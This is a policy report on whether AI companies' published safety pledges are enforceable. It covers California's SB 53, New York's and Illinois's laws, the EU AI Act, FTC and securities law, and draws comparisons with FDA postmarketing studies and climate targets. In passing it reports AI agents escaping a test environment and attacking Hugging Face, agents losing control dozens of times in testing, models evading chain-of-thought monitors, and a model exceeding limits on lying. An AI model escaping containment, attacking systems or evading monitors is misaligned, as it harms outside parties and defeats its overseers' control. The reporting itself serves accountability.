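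Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A California Assembly analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Model Republic points out that $1 million is a small sum for OpenAI, which it reports was worth $730 billion. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably harm the company more than the fine.

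### The missing risk tiers

The first serious tests of SB 53 have come from the Midas Project. In the first, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, the group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53's good-faith exception would be little help in such a case, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. But the ambiguous wording that OpenAI cited in its defence could help it, since the state must first show that the framework required the missing safeguard.

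The second allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. It names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. On 14 September, Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, in the Midas Project's view, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in every category. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of their system cards gave a tier in any category.

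Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told the reporters that companies can choose their own rules but then have to follow them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

OpenAI promises less than the accusation suggests. It says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", which allows it to leave them out in some cases. It defines tiers in only three of the categories and calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting, but it doesn't say those details will include a tier.

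OpenAI has a problem even if it never promised to publish tiers. The framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results by the day of release. If it didn't make the estimates, it may have failed to follow its framework. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI used in the cards, includes no assessment of loss of control.

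OpenAI's best answer may be that the assessment is in the Astra card under other headings. The card covers whether the model follows restrictions, how easy it is to monitor, and Apollo Research's tests for misbehaviour, all of which are relevant to loss of control. The Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, which the newer document treats as part of the same risk. It is debatable whether this amounts to the summary the law requires, because a reader can find many of the measurements but not OpenAI's conclusion about the category as a whole.

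The missing conclusion matters more for loss of control than for the other categories. A cyber tier would have told readers little, because OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Tier 2 for loss of control is partly defined by a model's ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. In its summary of the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors "under adversarial conditions". Astra may still belong in Tier 1, because this isn't the same as evading them reliably, but it is close enough that readers had good reason to want OpenAI's conclusion.

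OpenAI's promise to publish details of its assessments is best judged "kept in part". Whether the company broke the law is less certain, and only a court can settle that.

### What officials have done since

California has acted against OpenAI since September, but its public actions have centred on a different matter, an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation he had already opened, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

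California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. No court has tested these allegations yet.

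The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's incident rules are a poor fit for what happened. A loss of control that causes no death or bodily injury counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, has no such threshold. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counts each person the company misled as a separate violation.

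That law also lets private parties sue if they have lost money or property. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order, not damages. The case could show whether outsiders can sue over AI safety without waiting for the Attorney General, though the nonprofits may have trouble proving the kind of loss the law requires.

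California can also hold OpenAI to its word through negotiation. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed the cooperation of Attorney General Bonta, who negotiated concessions on safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A promise to a regulator is harder to abandon quietly than one in a system card, because the regulator keeps its own copy and can object. But the state can negotiate such promises only when a company needs something from it.

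Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law.

### Why companies promise less in binding documents

When the law requires a company to follow its framework, breaking any specific commitment in it could be a violation. The company can lower its legal risk by putting vague rules in the binding document and specific ones elsewhere.

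Anthropic did something like this just before SB 53 took effect. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the commitment to pause. Model Republic calls the new document significantly thinner and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic was therefore able to drop the pause commitment in February 2026 without changing the framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

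OpenAI has a similar arrangement. When it announced its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal document, defines what a model in each tier can do but doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires. It states only that OpenAI applies "appropriate" safeguards and "may" ask outside experts for input.

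Model Republic argues that this sets a bad example, because other companies will follow if the most safety-conscious one responds to the law by minimising its commitments. That may be right, but there is a case for having two documents. A company's researchers can put tentative thresholds and ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and revise them as they learn. If the whole policy were legally binding, lawyers would probably remove the parts that outsiders find most useful. The risk is that readers assume both documents are legally binding.

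The law also partly covers a company's voluntary safety policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to everything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not only to what it says about the framework the law requires. Anthropic is free to weaken its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can't knowingly claim that a safeguard against biological weapons is running when it isn't.

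Penalising false statements about catastrophic risk might lead companies to say less about it. Participants debated this in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One argued that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to disclose enough detail. That seems right, so it is very important how much detail the law requires.

California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be under SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice. The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify what they say. If the state accepts a framework that commits a company to almost nothing, government will have little to verify.

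### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together because they are all about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so it covers the rules in a framework but not an ordinary research plan. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

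The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The auditor could check, for instance, whether a company ran the tests in its framework. But Model Republic warns that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow. An audit doesn't make weak rules stronger, so some reformers also want outside bodies to write the standards.

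A federal law could override all three state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. By contrast, OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write the main features of the three state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

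The EU's approach is stricter on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's first safety commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). This partly addresses the problem of thin frameworks, because a signatory can't meet the commitment merely by following whatever rules it wrote.

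The European Commission enforces the AI Act and treats adherence to the code as evidence that a company is meeting the Act's requirements. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies. Signing the code doesn't make every statement in a system card legally binding. A dropped research plan would matter if the company needed the research to keep a risk acceptable, but probably not otherwise.

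Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

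Much of the evidence goes to the Commission instead of the public. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document it keeps for the EU. The Commission may therefore be able to check promises that the public can't read.

### When a broken promise deceives consumers

The United States also has a general consumer protection law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how it could apply to AI safety claims. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

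The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deceptive statements without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has long used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The main weakness of this power is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Once an order is in place, it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

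A promise to keep a safeguard fits this law better than a promise to do research, because few consumers choose a chatbot based on a study mentioned deep in a system card. If a company tells customers that its agents run in an isolated environment and they don't, it has made a false claim about the product. OpenAI's promise to fix the way GPT-5 ranks its instructions is a harder case. The promise mattered to developers who were deciding whether to build on the model, but the FTC would need evidence that those developers had seen it and that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for making it.

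Brinsa reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The day before, executives from several of the companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The FTC told CBS News that it opened the investigation in the summer, and officials said this was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not said which products or claims it is examining, so the investigation may have little to do with system cards.

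An FTC inquiry could still produce useful evidence. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to ask METR for information, and the New York Post reported that the agency was drafting orders that could require documents from companies and testimony from executives. Such records could show whether a company ever assigned anyone to a study it had announced, which outsiders almost never learn.

States have similar consumer laws. Fifteen states have jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

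### What companies tell investors

Investors can sue over false statements that consumers never read. US securities law forbids any company, public or private, from misleading investors about a material fact when they buy or sell its shares. Safety promises could be material if breaking them would expose the company to lawsuits, lost customers or a forced shutdown. However, courts tend to dismiss general claims, such as "safety is our top priority", as statements no reasonable investor would rely on.

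The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans and objectives for future operations. In a private lawsuit, a public company is protected if it identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. A pledge by Google or Meta to run a study would often qualify for this protection, and investors would also have to show that the pledge mattered to them.

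The safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't cover statements about the present. If a company says "we test every model for sabotage" rather than "we plan to test every model for sabotage," warnings about the future won't excuse the statement if the tests never took place. The safe harbor also doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from bringing its own case.

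The safe harbor also doesn't cover what a company says in an initial public offering. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but an AI company preparing to go public has a strong reason to check every safety promise it repeats to investors, and perhaps to leave some out.

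The table compares the main laws. None of them would normally punish a company for honestly announcing a study and later dropping it.

| Law | Kind of pledge it reaches | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Rules in the published framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Rules in the published framework | New York Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
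| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Rules in the published framework, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The state, with auditors checking compliance | An adverse audit, besides any state penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Measures a company relies on to keep systemic risk acceptable | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Promises and safety claims that mislead consumers | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of it |
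| California unfair competition law | Misleading safety claims and other unlawful or unfair practices | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
| US securities law | False statements to investors; plans have extra protection, except in initial public offerings | Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | Damages to investors; civil penalties |

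## What happens to similar promises in medicine and climate policy?

Drug companies finish most of the studies they owe after a drug goes on sale, though often late. About six in ten companies with climate targets for 2020 reported meeting them, and nearly a third stopped reporting on them without giving a result. Regulators and researchers have tracked both kinds of promise for years. US drug law can require a company to carry out a research plan, which AI laws rarely do.

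### Studies that drug companies owe after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug with some questions about it still open. Under "accelerated approval", for example, a company can sell a drug based on early signs that it works, but must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which covers the year to September 2024, distinguishes two kinds of study. A *postmarketing requirement* is a study a company must run by law, such as a confirmatory trial, an investigation of a serious safety risk or a test in children. A *postmarketing commitment* is one the company agrees to in writing, though no law requires it.

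A postmarketing commitment resembles a study pledge in a system card, but it is much easier to check. Postmarketing studies are expected to have a schedule, with dates for the final plan, the end of the study and the final report. Until the FDA accepts the study or excuses the company from it, the company must report its progress and explain any delay each year, around the anniversary of the drug's approval. The FDA lists the studies in a public database, which it updates every quarter.

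The FDA gives each study one of seven statuses. The table shows the status, as of September 2024, of the studies set in fiscal year 2018, at least six years earlier.

| Status | Meaning | Required studies (316) | Voluntary studies (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, and not yet due to start | 4% | 0% |
| Ongoing | On or ahead of the original schedule | 10% | 2% |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | 24% | 10% |
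| Terminated | Ended early, with no final report yet | 0% | 0% |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report | 6% | 6% |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has confirmed that the company met its obligation | 35% | 69% |
| Released | The FDA has excused the company | 20% | 13% |

Companies had fulfilled twice as large a share of voluntary studies as of required ones. The two groups contain different kinds of research, so this doesn't show that companies take promises more seriously than legal duties. Trials in children, for instance, often have to wait for safety results from adults. Some required studies can begin only in a public health emergency, so they may stay "pending" forever, much as the if-then rules in AI safety frameworks may never be triggered.

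"Delayed" can also be a harsh label, because the FDA generally judges a study by its original dates, even if it has since accepted that the company needs more time. "Released" is the category that AI pledges most obviously lack, because an AI company can decide for itself to drop a study, which a drug company can't do.

Of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024, 30% were behind schedule. The share was 41% among studies in children, 25% among safety studies and 17% among confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals.

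Many children's studies run late, even though the FDA publicly names companies that miss these deadlines and can grant extensions. In one letter, the FDA gave a company 45 days to explain why it had not submitted a study due in November 2024, and said it would post the letter online. When the FDA extends the deadline for a children's study, it counts the new date as the original one.

Companies were due to send the FDA 750 progress reports in fiscal 2024. They sent 78% on time and 9% late, and the FDA did not receive the other 13% that year. The FDA was also slow to publish its own report on fiscal 2024, announcing it in April 2026, almost 19 months after the year ended.

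### What stronger powers changed

A 1997 law made the FDA count post-approval drug studies every year, and the FDA (2003) published the first count in May 2003. At that time, it could require these studies only in a few situations, such as accelerated approvals. A 2007 law also let it require studies of serious safety risks. A company that misses a deadline for one of these safety studies now breaks the law unless it can show good cause.

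The 2007 law also required the FDA to review every unfinished study each year. The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that 1,636 studies were open when the law passed (by coincidence, the same number as in September 2024) and that 98% of them had been closed by the end of 2024.

That 98% includes studies that companies never completed. Of the 1,553 studies handled by the FDA's main drug centre, companies fulfilled 1,119, or 72%, and the FDA released them from another 406. Much of the early progress also came from clearing paperwork. At the first review, companies had already sent in final reports for 565 studies that the FDA had not yet closed. Reviewers couldn't determine the status of another 39, and 30 were missing from the database.

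The annual review probably helped. The number of fulfilled studies rose from 209 at the first review to 701 at the third. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how many studies companies would have finished anyway. Critics also doubted that the FDA was using its new powers enough. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the agency disputed a medical journal article's claim that it was doing too little to make companies complete required studies.

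There is better evidence that asking for a study matters at all. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) describes research finding that drugmakers rarely ran further studies of a drug's original use unless they were required to or had committed to it. This correlation doesn't establish that asking led to the studies, because the FDA tends to ask for them where it has doubts.

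In 2022, Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approvals. Companies now report on confirmatory trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The law also added an annual report by a coordinating council, according to the trade site Pharma Now. Confirmatory trials have the lowest rate of delay among the three main types of required study, but it's too early to credit the 2022 law for this. Long before it passed, a company could lose a drug's approval for neglecting the confirmatory trial.

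### Publishing the results of clinical trials

A finished study helps outsiders only if they can see the results. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a July 2026 article from a society for regulatory professionals, describes a sample of 88 trials that companies were due to run after approval. They had completed 76 and published results from 67 of those, often after long delays. RAPS also covered a smaller sample of voluntary commitments, in which companies had published only 14 of 29 studies in a peer-reviewed journal. The 67 also include trials with results posted on a public registry, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

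US law requires companies and universities to post the results of many trials on that registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completing them, even if the drug failed. The requirement doesn't cover the earliest trials in people or most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

In April 2026, the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered by the reporting law and past their deadline had no results on the registry. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, gives a lower figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. The group blames the way the law was written, because officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies to it.

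The legal duty to post results nevertheless seems to make a large difference. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 811 completed trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials covered by the law (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). Part of the gap may reflect who ran the trials, since companies post results more often than universities and hospitals do. But sponsors had posted results for only 46% of all industry-funded trials, so funding alone probably doesn't explain the 89%.

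Fines can't have had much direct effect, because the FDA has never imposed one. It can seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, and the government can withhold research grants, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott. The FDA first sends a private warning, and it sent 232 between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The next step is a formal notice. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more notices in October.

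When campaigners petitioned the FDA for tougher enforcement, it agreed to publish its early warnings but refused to start issuing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The possibility of a fine may still motivate some sponsors. Six of the eight notices on the FDA's list have a response letter, but eight cases are too few to prove much.

The independent tracker is *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford. It lists every overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days overdue, ranks sponsors, and totals the fines the government could have imposed. The tracker makes missing results easier to find, but its effect on sponsors is hard to measure. It covers trials due since January 2018, when the reporting rules effectively came into force, so there is no earlier period under the same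 rules for comparison.

In March 2026, instead of imposing fines, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them to publish missing results. TranspariMED expects them to publish hundreds of these results and says that similar reminders have worked well in Europe, but it isn't a neutral judge because it suggested the idea to the FDA. One legal scholar worried that the emails would be "more symbolic than substantive", and another wanted the FDA to impose fines.

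Half of the medicine trials in Europe were breaking a newer transparency law, according to a study cited in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). The European regulator announced new measures in July, a month after 20 health groups demanded action.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Company climate targets are closer to AI pledges because most are voluntary and companies report their own progress. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They used an annual survey in which companies report on their targets, and included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys.

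| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it without a result | 320 | 31% |

Counting only the companies that reported an outcome gives a success rate of 88% (633 of 721). This calculation has the same denominator problem as the invented audit of AI pledges, but it uses real data.

Not all of the targets that disappeared were failures. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's emissions, 63% would have missed the target and the rest would have met it. Some companies dropped a target as they set a more ambitious one. Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, but announced new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*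 (2025).

Only 3 of the 88 companies that missed their targets received media coverage for it, compared with 48 of those that met them. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets.

All three companies whose failures reached the press had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did 4–6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and both companies then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but Jiang and colleagues worry that honest companies may suffer more than those that hide a failure. Anthropic runs a similar risk when it admits on its Roadmap that its red-teaming fell short.

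Across the whole sample, missing a target had no clear effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. Announcing a target, however, had improved environmental ratings and long-term media sentiment. Companies therefore got much of the benefit when they announced the target, as AI companies can when they announce plans in a system card.

Outside attention is the factor most consistently linked to keeping promises. Companies met more of their targets, and dropped fewer, in countries with a freer press and when the media covered their emissions more. But large, well-run companies may both attract coverage and meet targets, so the evidence that attention helps is only suggestive.

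About 57% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared in countries with these laws. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. Another possibility is that companies in countries without such laws overstate their success.

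Financial incentives may also affect whether companies keep their climate promises. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), Jiang and colleagues studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards, especially when the company gave credible details. Companies with larger falls went on to cut their emissions more. The researchers think some companies follow through because they expect climate regulation to reward them later or because executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

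Far more companies will face the next round of deadlines. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of these targets are at risk.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these completion rates predicts how often AI companies keep their pledges. The FDA chooses most of the questions that drug companies must study and decides whether the answers are good enough, while AI companies usually do both themselves.

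A drug's formula also stays the same for decades, so a safety study that takes six years can still protect patients. OpenAI, by contrast, retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it. An AI safety study on the FDA's usual timetable would often cover a model that hardly anyone still uses. Research on a lasting problem such as emotional reliance could still be useful, since the results can apply to later models.

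Drug researchers also have settled methods, so they can usually agree before a trial how many patients they need and what result would count as a benefit. AI companies are still inventing many of their tests, and a test may stop being useful before the study ends. OpenAI replaced its emotional reliance test within a year of publishing the test's first results.

The FDA's system could handle an AI lab's promise to run a particular test and publish the results, and its list of statuses would be a useful starting point for a public register of AI pledges. It would work less well for a promise to keep monitoring a model, because ongoing monitoring has no final report.

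Climate targets are closer to AI pledges in that they don't need a regulator's approval and companies often replace them. But most climate targets have a number and a year. A pledge such as "as monitorable as possible" has neither, so a company can gradually drop it without ever recording a missed target.

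## What would make these pledges credible?

AI companies could make their pledges much more credible by giving each one a numerical target, a deadline and a test of completion, and by reporting the outcome in the next system card. This would take little effort, and no company needs to wait for a law to do it. But a company could still grade itself generously, so outsiders also need to see internal records, and companies that ignore their promises have to face consequences.

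The remedies follow from the ways pledges fail:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is too vague to test | OpenAI on keeping chains of thought "as monitorable as possible" | A completion test, written with the pledge |
| There is no date | OpenAI's promised fix for how GPT-5 ranks instructions | A deadline, and a report in the next card |
| The company changes the pledge silently | Anthropic's removal of commitments from its Transparency Hub | A dated notice that preserves the old wording |
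| The company grades itself | Google's assurance that it had tested the new Deep Think | Outside reviewers who can see internal records |
| Failure costs nothing | xAI's release of a model that exceeded its own limit on lying | Fines, or conditions on the next release |

### A public register

Vague wording, missing dates and unannounced changes are largely problems of record-keeping. On the day a company publishes a system card, it could enter each of the card's pledges in a public register. Each entry would have a number, the exact wording, a deadline, a completion test and the job title of the person responsible. The company would later add the outcome and a link to the evidence. Listing a job title matters because a promise can easily lapse when the person who wrote it changes jobs.

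The FDA's database of drug studies and Anthropic's Roadmap log both work much like this, but the log leaves out the pledges in Anthropic's system cards.

Each new card would then include a short section on the pledges still open from earlier cards. For each pledge, the company would show evidence that it had kept it, set a new date and explain why, or withdraw it. This section might do more good than the register itself, because people already read the cards. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI would have had to say whether it had fixed the way GPT-5 ranks instructions. In the Astra card, it would have had to mention its investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol's test results disagreed with its user trials, even if the work wasn't finished.

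If a lab changed a pledge between system cards, it would need to publish a notice showing the old and new wording side by side. An outside group should also keep a copy of the register of pledges, since companies can edit their own pages.

Pledges also need to define their important terms. The dispute over Mythos Preview arose largely because Anthropic had not defined "publicly deploy". By contrast, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, begins its definition of "deploy" with making a model available to a third party.

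A company could cheat by leaving out awkward pledges. That would be harder under a rule that it must number every "we will", "we plan" or "we intend" statement about future safety work, because readers could report any it missed.

### Rewriting the GPT-4o pledge

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote, "We intend to further study the potential for emotional reliance", and said it would also study audio in combination with other features. A version that an auditor could check might read:

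> Under pledge 2024-07, OpenAI will publish a trial of how using ChatGPT affects emotional dependence, no later than 8 August 2025. At least 500 adults will complete at least four weeks of use, randomly assigned to voice or text and to memory on or off. OpenAI will publish the results for each group and by amount of use, whatever they show. The head of safety research owns this pledge.

The number, date, sample size and job title are invented. The design is realistic, though, because it resembles the trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab went on to run. Each outcome code would now have a fairly clear meaning:

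| Code | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Kept | OpenAI publishes a trial that meets every condition by 8 August 2025 |
| Kept late | It publishes the same thing after that date but before the audit's cut-off |
| Kept in part | It publishes a trial that lacks something, such as the comparison of memory on and off |
| Changed openly | It posts a notice that withdraws or replaces the pledge |
| Not kept | The deadline passes with no trial and no notice |
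| Still open | The audit's cut-off comes before 8 August 2025 |
| Cannot be told | This shouldn't arise, because OpenAI has promised to publish |

The real trial would count as "kept in part" because it met the deadline and the minimum size but didn't test the effect of memory. The study's due date would not be in dispute.

OpenAI could still meet the terms of this pledge without achieving its purpose. A study could be large and long enough but, like the real trial, include few of the heavy users who seem most at risk. Adding more conditions would help only up to a point. A better solution would be to put a one-line statement of purpose beside the completion test, so that an auditor could record that the company had met the test but not answered the question.

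Researchers may also find a better design halfway through. In that case OpenAI should change the pledge openly, and no one should treat the change as a failure.

### Would companies promise less?

Probably the most serious objection to holding companies to their pledges is that a company might prefer to promise nothing once its lawyers saw the rewritten pledge. Anthropic's thin legal framework is some evidence for this, and so are the climate targets that disappeared in countries with mandatory disclosure.

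It would do little harm if companies stopped making vague pledges. If OpenAI had written nothing about studying emotional reliance, readers would have known that it had found a risk and announced no plan to investigate it. It would be worse if companies stopped announcing ambitious plans. A company afraid of being marked down for missing a goal might not have set one as uncertain as Anthropic's on automated red-teaming.

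To limit this loss, the register could label each entry a commitment or a research plan, much as AI Lab Watch suggests. A company could then drop a plan without penalty as long as it said it had done so.

Companies would also need a reason not to stay silent. A later law or an industry standard could require them to state, for every serious problem a card leaves unsolved, either what they will do about it or that they plan no further work. Few companies would want to say publicly that they plan no further work, so most would probably make a pledge. SB 53 doesn't include this requirement.

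### Letting outsiders see the records

Even a complete register would be the company's own account. Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports run to hundreds of pages, but Brittney Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that length does not guarantee completeness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

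A company could give the full register to its staff, its board and outside reviewers, much as Anthropic shares its unredacted Roadmap internally. The public version would show each pledge's number, deadline and outcome but leave out details that might help an attacker. This should address most concerns about sensitive information. The company might still have to keep a few entries private for a time, such as a promise to fix a weakness that nobody else has found.

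Staff who can read the full register can also spot false entries. An engineer might know that nobody started a study listed as under way. SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection would probably not cover that engineer. A federal draft from June 2026 would have forbidden developers of frontier models to retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). To be useful here, whistleblower protection would have to cover any false entry, including one about emotional reliance.

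Outside reviewers can find errors that ordinary readers can't, as METR did with the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, wants outside scrutiny of this kind to become routine. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

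In *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI and its co-authors propose that auditors verify companies' claims and compare their practices with their stated policies. They include addiction to AI among the risks to examine, so a pledge about emotional reliance would be within an auditor's remit. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could probably confirm that a promised filter was running during the audit.
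- At AAL-2, auditors see more internal records and look at the whole company. They could check whether anyone had worked on a promised study, or whether monitoring had continued between reports.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require still less trust in the company, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out serious deception. Neither level is feasible yet.

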